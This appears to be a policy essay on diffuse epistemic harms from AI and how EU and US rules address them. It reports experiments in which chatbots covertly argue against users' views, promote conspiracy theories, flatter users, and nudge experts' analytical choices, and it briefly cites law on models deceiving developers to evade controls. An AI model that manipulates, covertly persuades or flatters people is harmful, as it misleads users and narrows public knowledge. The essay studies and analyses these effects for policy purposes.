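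Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who have not agreed to an argument. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

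The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users to debate it. One likely reason the covert effect was small is that a single economic policy may come up rarely in two months of recipes, emails and homework. Some of the covert effect may also have worn off before the final survey, because the covert conversations were spread over weeks while the open one came at the end.

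Other experiments have mostly also found that open conversation with AI persuades people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, with 19,145 participants, that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, Claude by the most and Grok by the least. In an American election experiment described by Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot for about six minutes, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that these volunteers knew they were in an experiment and that nobody measured how they voted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour and also reports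 sizable effects.

Whether AI persuasion damages knowledge depends on what the AI argues for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the harm, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Participants rated the AI that misled them as more informative than the one that debunked the theory, so the protection came largely from the developer's choices and later correction.

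### Convergence

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them after being offered ideas from GPT-4. Other participants judged the AI-assisted stories better and more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled one another more. The experiment measured the writers' output rather than their knowledge or beliefs. The forty traffic papers show the same pattern of individual gains and a collective loss of variety.

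The one large population study is of scientists. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received more citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning rather than chatbots. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, and it works best where data are plentiful, so those who used it may already have been working on popular topics.

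Advice can narrow behaviour as well as ideas. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and this changed participants' planned and actual spending but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. Cutting back may be sound advice for one household, but if millions received it in the same month, retail sales would fall noticeably. The experiment measured individuals and did not test for that effect.

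### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, participants who got a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

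Results on political attitudes conflict. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found in experiments with 3,285 people that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made political views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect, and people saw it as biased. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that an AI told to strengthen those views did so. In the American election experiment, supporters who chatted with a bot on their own side became firmer in their support, which is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' results. The findings may differ because praising people has a different effect from arguing their case for them, or because the groups measured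 strength of opinion differently. All of these experiments involved brief conversations with individuals, so they cannot show whether years of using an agreeable assistant harden political views across a country.

### Reliance and skill

AI can influence people without winning an argument if they accept its suggestions without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. On four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for that option. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

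Most participants remembered their decisions correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The evidence that the agent influenced the final recommendation is weaker. Its lean on that question shifted recommendations by about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although its leans on the earlier choices predicted 82% of recommendations in an exploratory analysis.

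Both options were always defensible, so no individual specialist made a mistake, and the harm would appear only across many specialists. In the experiment, a coin flip decided each agent's lean, so the specialists' choices varied. If all the agents came from one company and leaned the same way, the specialists would mostly make the same choice, and a reviewer comparing their reports might take their agreement as confirmation.

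The evidence for skill loss is stronger than one might expect after so short a period of AI use. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but in a later exam without it, students who had used it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. The doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. That study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload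 could explain part of the fall. Both studies measured skill loss when the tool was absent. The loss matters less if the tool is always available, but it still matters for people who have to check the tool's output.

### Trust in genuine material

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true scandals fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, such denials raised support for the politician when the scandal came as a written report, but largely failed when there was video. The experiments took place before convincing synthetic video became easy to make, so video may now give less protection against false denials.

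In a BBC survey that accompanied the European Broadcasting Union's report, about 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. An AI company's mistake could therefore damage a newspaper's reputation. However, respondents were predicting their own reactions, and nobody has shown that people react this way.

### The scarcity of population evidence

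One in five Britons now uses AI to access news, according to a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator (Ponsford, 2026). *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) quotes the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news and trust in news had fallen to 37%, its lowest since 2015. The broadcasters present these two trends together as a warning, but the figures do not show that chatbots lowered trust. Usage figures show how many people AI could affect, but they don't measure how much it has affected them.

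Small effects are also difficult to see in polls. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about three. If AI lowered trust by one point a year, comparing two consecutive annual polls would not reliably reveal it. After five years the fall would be visible, but elections, wars and changes in the media could also explain it. Randomised experiments can rule out such explanations for individuals, but they are hard to run on whole countries, and people who avoid chatbots still read articles and talk to neighbours that chatbots have influenced. So apart from the study of scientists, which is correlational, researchers have measured very little of what AI does to a society's knowledge, and the results for individuals do not provide an estimate of the risk.

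### The sceptics' case

Sceptics find the same evidence reassuring. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments but argues that a campaign's harder task is getting their attention, which experimenters simply pay for. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, once the cost of reaching people is included, a useful but limited saving on the $100 for traditional campaigning. In a study of over 42,000 people that Simon describes, tailoring messages to a person's views and background made them little more persuasive, which weakens the case for fearing individually targeted propaganda.

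Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of the persuasive effects outside studies. Predictions about AI in the 2024 elections also look exaggerated in hindsight. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half of the AI-made items from that year's elections were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These findings, together with the 1-point result after eight weeks and the chatbots' good performance against foreign propaganda, make it difficult to maintain that AI has been swinging elections.

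If AI had moved voters outside experiments by anything like the 13 points it moves them in experiments, somebody would have noticed. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed, because chatbot conversations are private and a campaign that moved opinion by a point would be indistinguishable from polling error.

The sceptics' evidence concerns deliberate persuasion and fakes, where the persuader has to find an audience. Convergence, dependence and lost skill, however, all arise from ordinary use. Someone who opens a chatbot to draft a traffic paper is already giving it their attention, and the specialists who followed their agents' leanings were not targets of any campaign. The sceptics' case is therefore strong on elections but has little bearing on these harms, for which the best evidence is still a handful of short experiments.

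That reply is also risky, because it can excuse any lack of evidence indefinitely. One way to avoid this is to extend the eight-week trial. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so it could compare covert persuasion with ordinary use, but not ordinary use with no use. Researchers could repeat it with a group that has no chatbot, and ask all participants at the end to list every cause of congestion and every remedy they can think of. If chatbot users' lists were as long and varied as those from the group without one, the worry about convergence would be much weaker. If they were shorter or more alike, sceptics would have to explain why that does not matter.

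## Why do these harms resist quantitative risk assessment?

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati note in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that such definitions usually assume someone can attach a meaningful probability to an unwanted event. To assess risk this way, an assessor has to define the damage, find its cause, measure how many people it reaches, estimate its probability and rate its severity. For a factory press, the maintenance log and repair bills supply almost all of this information. For the forty traffic papers, every step is difficult, and research could remove only some of the difficulty.

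### Defining the damage

To measure these harms, an assessor must first know what counts as harm. Sometimes the assessor can judge beliefs by whether they are true. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, they could count a rise in belief as harm because they regarded the theories as false. Most policy opinions can't be judged this way. If a chatbot turns someone against rent control, an economist and a tenants' union may disagree about whether that person has learned something or been misled.

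The assessor could instead judge how an opinion changed, regardless of what the new opinion is. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Counting deceptions would work for a chatbot that lies about a candidate. It would miss the traffic papers, which deceive nobody, even though residents cannot inspect a question about housing that never appears.

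Researchers also partly define the harm when they choose what to measure. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe that most research on AI persuasion measures how much attitudes change when people have to engage with the AI, but not whether people consider such outreach legitimate. A voter may feel wronged by an AI's canvassing message without changing their mind, and an attitude scale would record no effect.

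Even the direction of an effect can depend on what the AI replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, because it works by supplying a great deal of information. For that to happen, the information would have to be more accurate than the campaign material it displaces, and people would have to be able to absorb it. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The same conversation might therefore help a voter who would otherwise have read misleading leaflets but harm one who would have read a good newspaper.

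### Finding the cause

Even if the assessor settles for a working definition, and counts it as damage when residents can name fewer remedies for congestion than before, they must still show that chatbots are responsible. Cities publish their papers online, consultants copy from them, and AI companies may train later models on them, so early papers help shape later ones. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that harm from AI often arises through such interactions between models, institutions and incentives, and appears only after a long delay. After ten years, it would be hard to separate the chatbots' contribution from the effects of consultants' habits or the decline of local newspapers.

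Cities that never use chatbots would make a poor comparison group because their officials still read papers from cities that do. A transport ministry could partly get around this by drawing lots to decide which cities get a chatbot in the first year and which in the third. Council papers from before 2022 would provide a baseline for later papers, but hardly anyone recorded what residents could have said about congestion then. This experiment would detect early, direct effects much better than slow ones that spread from city to city.

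Showing that AI had no effect is just as hard. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, with a polling error that large, a one-point Republican gain from AI could have gone undetected.

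### Measuring exposure

Planners who prepare for earthquakes divide risk into hazard (the earthquake), exposure (the people and buildings in its path) and vulnerability (how easily these come to harm). Zanotti and colleagues apply the same division to AI. They point out that a system with little power to hurt any one person, such as the software that recommends posts on a large social platform, can still be risky because it reaches so many people. Planners can map an earthquake zone, but exposure to general-purpose chatbots is harder to measure because people use them for tasks the developers did not foresee and the number of users keeps changing.

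AI can also reach people without influencing them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) considers both whether a person receives a message and whether they accept it. Estimates of how many people AI reaches depend heavily on the question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults, found that 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. In one midterm campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of the voters targeted by a texting chatbot replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 targeted. None of these figures would include someone who reads an AI-drafted traffic paper, because that person has not used AI.

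Better data would probably help most at this step. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is. AI companies could count how often users ask about politics and how long those conversations last. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that private providers hold most of the knowledge about the causes and extent of AI's risks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check estimates. A law that gave researchers access to the providers' data could make those checks easier.

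### Estimating probability

Public debate narrows gradually, so an assessor cannot count instances of it as a factory counts breakdowns. The assessor has to choose a threshold, for example by estimating the chance that in ten years residents will name a third fewer remedies for a problem. No society has used chatbots for that long, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Zanotti and colleagues call this severe uncertainty, in which people may be able to foresee an outcome but cannot say how probable it is. They think general-purpose AI is especially prone to it because its possible uses are so open-ended.

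Statisticians can work with a range of probabilities when they cannot justify a single figure, but a wide range may not help anyone decide. Suppose assessors put the chance of the narrowing between 5% and 80%, and a city manages to value the loss at €10 million. The expected damage is then between €0.5 million and €8 million, so the city still cannot tell whether a €2 million safeguard is worth buying.

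The range would shrink with experience if the technology didn't keep changing. Chen and colleagues found that models differ in persuasiveness, so an estimate based on one company's model may not fit a rival's model or the same company's next one.

### Rating severity

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. It combines AP-NORC's 21% with the two effects from the eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (1 point for covert argument and 21 points for one open conversation). It assumes that everyone in the 21% uses AI, that every chatbot pushes the same way on the same question, and that nobody else changes their mind.

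0.21 × 1 point = 0.21 points

0.21 × 21 points = 4.41 points

Public opinion would shift by between about 0.2 and 4.4 points. The lower figure would be too small for any poll to detect, while the higher one could decide a close referendum. Almost all of the twentyfold gap comes from not knowing which kind of conversation people have. The poll's margin of error, 2.9 points either way, moves the higher figure only between 3.8 and 5.0. Basing the estimate on the 10% who turn to AI to decide their vote would roughly halve both figures.

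The assumption that every chatbot pushes the same way matters because opposing shifts can cancel out. If chatbots argued against each user's existing view, as the covert chatbot in the trial did, and the country were evenly divided, supporters and opponents would change sides in equal numbers. At the higher effect, about four adults in a hundred would change their answer, but the polls would not move. An assessor would have to decide whether to measure the harm by the net shift, which is zero, or by the number of people whose minds an AI had changed.

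Severity is even harder to estimate because it depends on how long the effect lasts. If the 4.4 points faded as fast as the AI's effect did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.6 would be left after five to ten months. That is a small loss for a country's general climate of opinion, but a referendum held in the week of the conversations would have produced a lasting law.

Finally, even if all these doubts were resolved and the shift was exactly 4.4 points in favour of a higher minimum wage, that figure would not show whether the shift was a harm. Voters might have learned something true about wages and prices, or they might have believed invented statistics. If every statistic was sound, some people would still welcome an informed public while others would object that a few companies had moved a national vote. No market or insurer sets a price on any of these outcomes, whereas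 damage to a machine can be valued by the cost of repairing it.

### What perfect data would leave open

Even complete data would not settle how serious these harms are, because somebody would still have to decide how much each effect matters. Suppose researchers could record everything in two identical countries for ten years, one with chatbots and one without. This would remove the problems of missing data, long delays and having no unaffected population. They might find that residents of the country with chatbots can name four remedies for congestion on average, against seven in the other, but that its councils publish their papers in half the time and twice as many residents read them because they are clearer. The assessor would then know the cause, the exposure and the size of the effect, but not whether three forgotten remedies matter more than quicker, clearer papers with more readers.

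That decision is an instance of normative ambiguity, or disagreement about values, which the risk governance scheme separates from disagreement about evidence. Orwat and colleagues trace it to several sources in AI regulation. Lawmakers deliberately leave rights and public values open so that they can apply to new situations, and many existing laws are better suited to judges, who decide particular cases afterwards, than to engineers, who need a rule beforehand. Several activities may threaten the same value, and people weigh them differently. Some values, such as the common good, have had too little public debate for any interpretation to be generally accepted. Diffuse epistemic harms mostly threaten values of this last kind. *Normative Challenges* suggests that a loss of trust across society could be one way to make the common good concrete.

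Regulators of workplace chemicals can use research on how much exposure causes how much illness. For rights and public values, the paper argues, science can explain how an AI system causes an effect but cannot set the level at which the effect becomes unacceptable. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a regulator who permits some level of a toxic dust is also making a value judgement. But everyone involved agrees that lung disease is bad, while people who disagree about convergence of opinion may not agree that less of it would be better.

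Orwat and colleagues list eight problems with putting numbers on such risks, and several apply directly here. A number can look neutral while hiding the choices behind it. The right balance of errors also varies with the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, and criminal courts about convicting the innocent. People who design software to flag misleading political posts must likewise choose between letting more falsehoods through and suppressing more true statements, and an accuracy score cannot settle that choice. The paper's objection to sliding scales applies less well. It is that a violation of a fundamental right should not count as acceptable merely because it is small, but a small loss in the variety of opinion usually violates nobody's rights, and most people would accept some loss in return for something useful.

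### The dispute over neutral models

The US dispute over politically neutral AI illustrates normative ambiguity. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that includes ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts.

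Supporters of the order think a model is politically biased if it presents systemic racism as established fact. Critics reply that avoiding the idea is also biased, and that a government cannot define neutrality by naming one ideology to exclude. The two sides could agree on exactly what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it was biased.

They disagree partly because neutrality has several reasonable meanings. A model might give the main parties' positions equal space, report each view in proportion to how many people or experts hold it, or follow the evidence even when that favours one party. It would answer a question about whether humans are warming the climate differently under each rule.

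AI companies have chosen between these meanings in building their tests for political bias. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias, such as the model voicing opinions of its own or dismissing the user's. A month later Anthropic published a test that sends a model matching requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps both equally well. OpenAI's GPT-5 was even-handed on 89% of the pairs. The results differ partly because OpenAI counted all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics, and partly because the companies were looking for different things.

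Researchers can make either test more reliable, but they cannot establish which one measures neutrality. Orwat and colleagues warn that an official metric changes how people understand the value it is supposed to measure. If agencies adopted matching requests as their standard, developers would train their models to meet it, and "neutral" would come to mean balanced between two parties. The forty traffic papers would pass easily because they are moderate and fair to everyone.

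### Would better measurement solve the problem?

One objection is that these are the problems of a young science. Economists once had no agreed measure of unemployment, and they still argue about whether to count people who have given up looking for work, yet governments publish the figure every month and base policy on it. On this view, a convention is enough for policy, and researchers could agree on one for measuring the health of public knowledge.

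The comparison with unemployment is good up to a point. Disagreement at the edges of a definition does not prevent useful measurement, and a yearly survey of how many remedies for a public problem people can name would be informative even if imperfect. But the unemployment figure can guide policy because almost everyone wants less involuntary unemployment. There is no such agreement about convergence of opinion, so a government would not know from a rise in an index of it what to do.

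Paz rejects the objection more completely, arguing that no refinement of risk models will help because companies adapt to whatever regulators measure and the harm shifts to what they don't. This goes too far, since *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* is a general argument about complex systems and reports no case in which better measurement failed. Its own proposals, simulation and constant monitoring, also depend on measurement. Companies' adaptation is a reason for regulators to change their measures periodically and keep some of them secret.

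Measurement could still end the dispute if it showed no effect, because there would be no loss to value. That is a good reason to fund the research, even for someone who doubts it will ever quantify the risk.

### Should governments regulate what nobody can measure?

The opposite objection is that governments should leave an effect alone if nobody can measure it. The costs of regulation are certain, and without a measure nobody can show that a rule has worked or should be repealed. Past alarm about AI and elections has also gone beyond the evidence. The most serious worry is that a government free to act against unmeasured damage to public knowledge could describe its opponents' opinions as that damage. Critics of the order on "woke AI" believe this has already happened.

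A general rule that governments may regulate only harms they can measure would also rule out existing protections. Democracies keep the ballot secret without estimating how many votes intimidation would otherwise change, and courts protect reputation and privacy although neither has a natural unit. Saying that nobody can measure a harm may also mean that the effect is absent, too small to detect, or large but with no agreed value. The range from 0.2 to 4.4 points includes a shift that no government would worry about and one that could decide a referendum.

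Regulators who wait for a measurement are choosing who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Orwat and colleagues describe the same choice in deciding which AI systems count as high-risk, where a regulator can err by burdening a harmless product or by letting a harmful one through. Regulators who address only measured harms always favor the second mistake, which is a defensible preference but not a scientific one.

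These replies do not remove the worry about power, which limits the kind of rule that an unmeasured harm can justify. Ballot secrecy works because it concerns conduct that anyone can observe, so officials do not have to judge whether a voter's opinion is healthy. By the same reasoning, a government might require the forty cities to state which papers a chatbot drafted, since a clerk could check compliance and a later council could easily drop the rule. A rule against "narrow" papers would require an official to decide how narrow was too narrow, with no measurement to support the decision if a city objected.

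## Which harms do current AI laws and company policies cover?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, might require the forty cities to disclose their use of a chatbot. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A careful official approved each traffic paper, so the cities could publish them without disclosing the chatbot's role. The exemption makes sense if the danger is false text, because a reviewer can catch errors. But it does not address convergence, because an official who reviews one paper cannot see that forty are alike.

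Other AI rules depend on similar details. Lawmakers and companies have set thresholds based on computing power, deaths, dollars or "significant harm", and one word in a definition can determine whether a rule covers a gradual loss of public knowledge.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for products and uses that lawmakers consider riskier. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models.

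Article 5 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, includes a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To enforce it, a regulator must show that the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, that it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

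Suppose a company released a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy, like the one in the eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. A regulator could plausibly call the technique deceptive. But in the trial it moved attitudes by the equivalent of only one percentage point, and a change in attitude is not itself a decision. Even if some users then voted differently, a court would struggle to say who had suffered significant harm.

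Parts of the wording do suit gradual harms. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, and the harm may fall on a group. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also accept that harms to vulnerable people may accumulate over time. A companion chatbot that slowly led a lonely man to give away his savings could therefore break the law even if no single conversation did much damage. But his total loss would be large, whereas a diffuse harm may stay small for each person. The Act leaves open whether many insignificant losses can add up to one significant harm to a group. This question does not arise for the traffic papers, because nobody used a manipulative technique.

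The Act gives elections some extra protection by classifying systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. An ordinary chatbot that happens to influence its users' votes falls outside this category because its developer does not intend it to.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk uses on this list by 16 months, to December 2027. It also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which are both discrete harms with identifiable victims. The amendments did not change the definitions of risk and systemic risk or the wording of the manipulation ban. *Digital Omnibus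 Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the changes as mainly to deadlines and supervision.

One less noticed amendment does concern knowledge. The original Act required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The duty applies to public authorities that use AI, so it affects the forty city governments more directly than most of the Act does. A city could probably meet it with a training course, which might teach officials to ask a chatbot for unusual options, but the duty does not extend to residents who read the result.

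### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

For general-purpose models, the Act uses the broader category of systemic risk. This includes actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to people's health, security or fundamental rights, or to "the society as a whole". A model's reach is also part of the definition. A narrowing of public debate could be a negative effect on society as a whole.

But the definition covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model two years behind the best could have written the forty traffic papers just as uniformly. Convergence comes from many people relying on similar models, so it is hard to call it specific to the most capable ones. Persuasion might meet this condition more easily, if the most advanced models are also the most persuasive.

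Because such capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate other models based on criteria that include how many people use them.

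The Commission appointed independent experts to draft guidance on these duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, so it may no longer single out the most advanced ones. They ask the Commission to raise the threshold, consider tests of capability, or state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Any of these changes would keep the rules focused on the companies most likely to create new dangers, but would make the rules less suited to addressing convergence, which may depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is.

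### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but is vague about how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those following the Code also comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

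Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at the public on a large scale or at people who make important decisions. This definition is wider than the ban in Article 5 because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and does not require significant harm to a particular person or group. It would probably cover a chatbot that covertly argued for one policy with millions of users, but not the effect described in the traffic papers, because nobody planned that effect or aimed it at anyone.

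When companies compile the risks a model might pose, they must also look beyond these four and draw on a longer list of examples in Appendix 1 of the Code. The examples include risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, and public mental health, as well as risks from false content and concentration of power. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) distinguishes this broad first step from the four risks that need particular attention. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also fits epistemic harm fairly well, since it includes a tendency to produce misinformation or to obscure sources, the number of people using a model, and interactions between AI systems.

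A conscientious company that listed the narrowing of public debate as a risk to democratic processes would next have to decide whether that risk was systemic. The main obstacle would be the Act's requirement, repeated in the Code, that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk has some of the other features that the Code asks companies to consider. It grows with a model's reach and may be hard to reverse, but it does not materialise rapidly or depend on a few actors with a disproportionate effect. The company could reasonably conclude that the risk was not systemic and assess it no further.

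Going further would require estimating the risk's probability and severity and comparing the result with tiers set in advance. CSET explains that these tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities. A tier for biological weapons might be defined by how well a model guides a novice through laboratory work. A tier for convergence is much harder to write, because even a model with modest capabilities can make everyone's drafts alike.

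The Code recognises the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but applies it modestly. When identifying risks, companies should consider how fast models are advancing and how fast people are adopting them. If the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories must interpret it by the probability and severity of the harm.

Outsiders may never learn how a company reasoned about a risk. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries of their safety documents only in limited circumstances. A company could consider the effects on democratic debate, dismiss them for poor reasons and explain this only to the regulator.

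### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, came closer to covering diffuse epistemic harm than the final version. One of its six systemic risks was large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and its examples of the damage included election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge. The forty traffic papers are a small case of homogenised knowledge, so a company following that draft would have had good reason to consider them.

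By March 2025, when the European Commission published its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the list of risks that companies would always have to assess had shrunk to four. Automated AI research had been dropped, and large-scale discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for potential consideration. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the EU AI Act protested that this made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The third draft also removed key performance indicators, numerical measures of whether a company was meeting its commitments, and said the final Code was not expected to include them. It made the reporting commitments more specific instead.

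The final Code kept the four risks but partly answered the lawmakers' complaint. Companies must now draw on the wider examples when they compile their lists, though they still decide which of those risks are systemic. The Code did not restore loss of trust in the media or homogenisation of knowledge by name. The definition of manipulation also changed. The first draft included effects on the public that could arise without any plan, whereas the final definition requires a strategy. This makes the duty easier to test, since evaluators can ask a model to manipulate people and measure the result, but it leaves out the effects of ordinary use.

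### US state laws

In September 2025 California became the first US state to enact a law on the most advanced AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage "catastrophic risk" and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

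A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

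If chatbots persuaded thousands of parents over ten years that a vaccine was unnecessary, and 60 children died as a result, the death toll would pass the threshold. The law would still not apply, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not among the three kinds of conduct. Public ignorance that causes no deaths is even further from meeting the definition.

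The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This makes sense for weapons, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, but it suits diffuse epistemic harm badly. Any guide to traffic policy covers road charges, extra buses and staggered working hours, and the forty papers were a problem because everyone received the same familiar information. Deception counts as a critical safety incident only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk, so deceiving the public does not qualify.

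New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The original threshold for "critical harm" was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments the governor negotiated became law on 27 March 2026 and replaced this threshold with California's definition of catastrophic risk (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new wording specifies harm from a single incident. The amendments therefore lowered the number of victims required but made the law less able to cover harms that accumulate.

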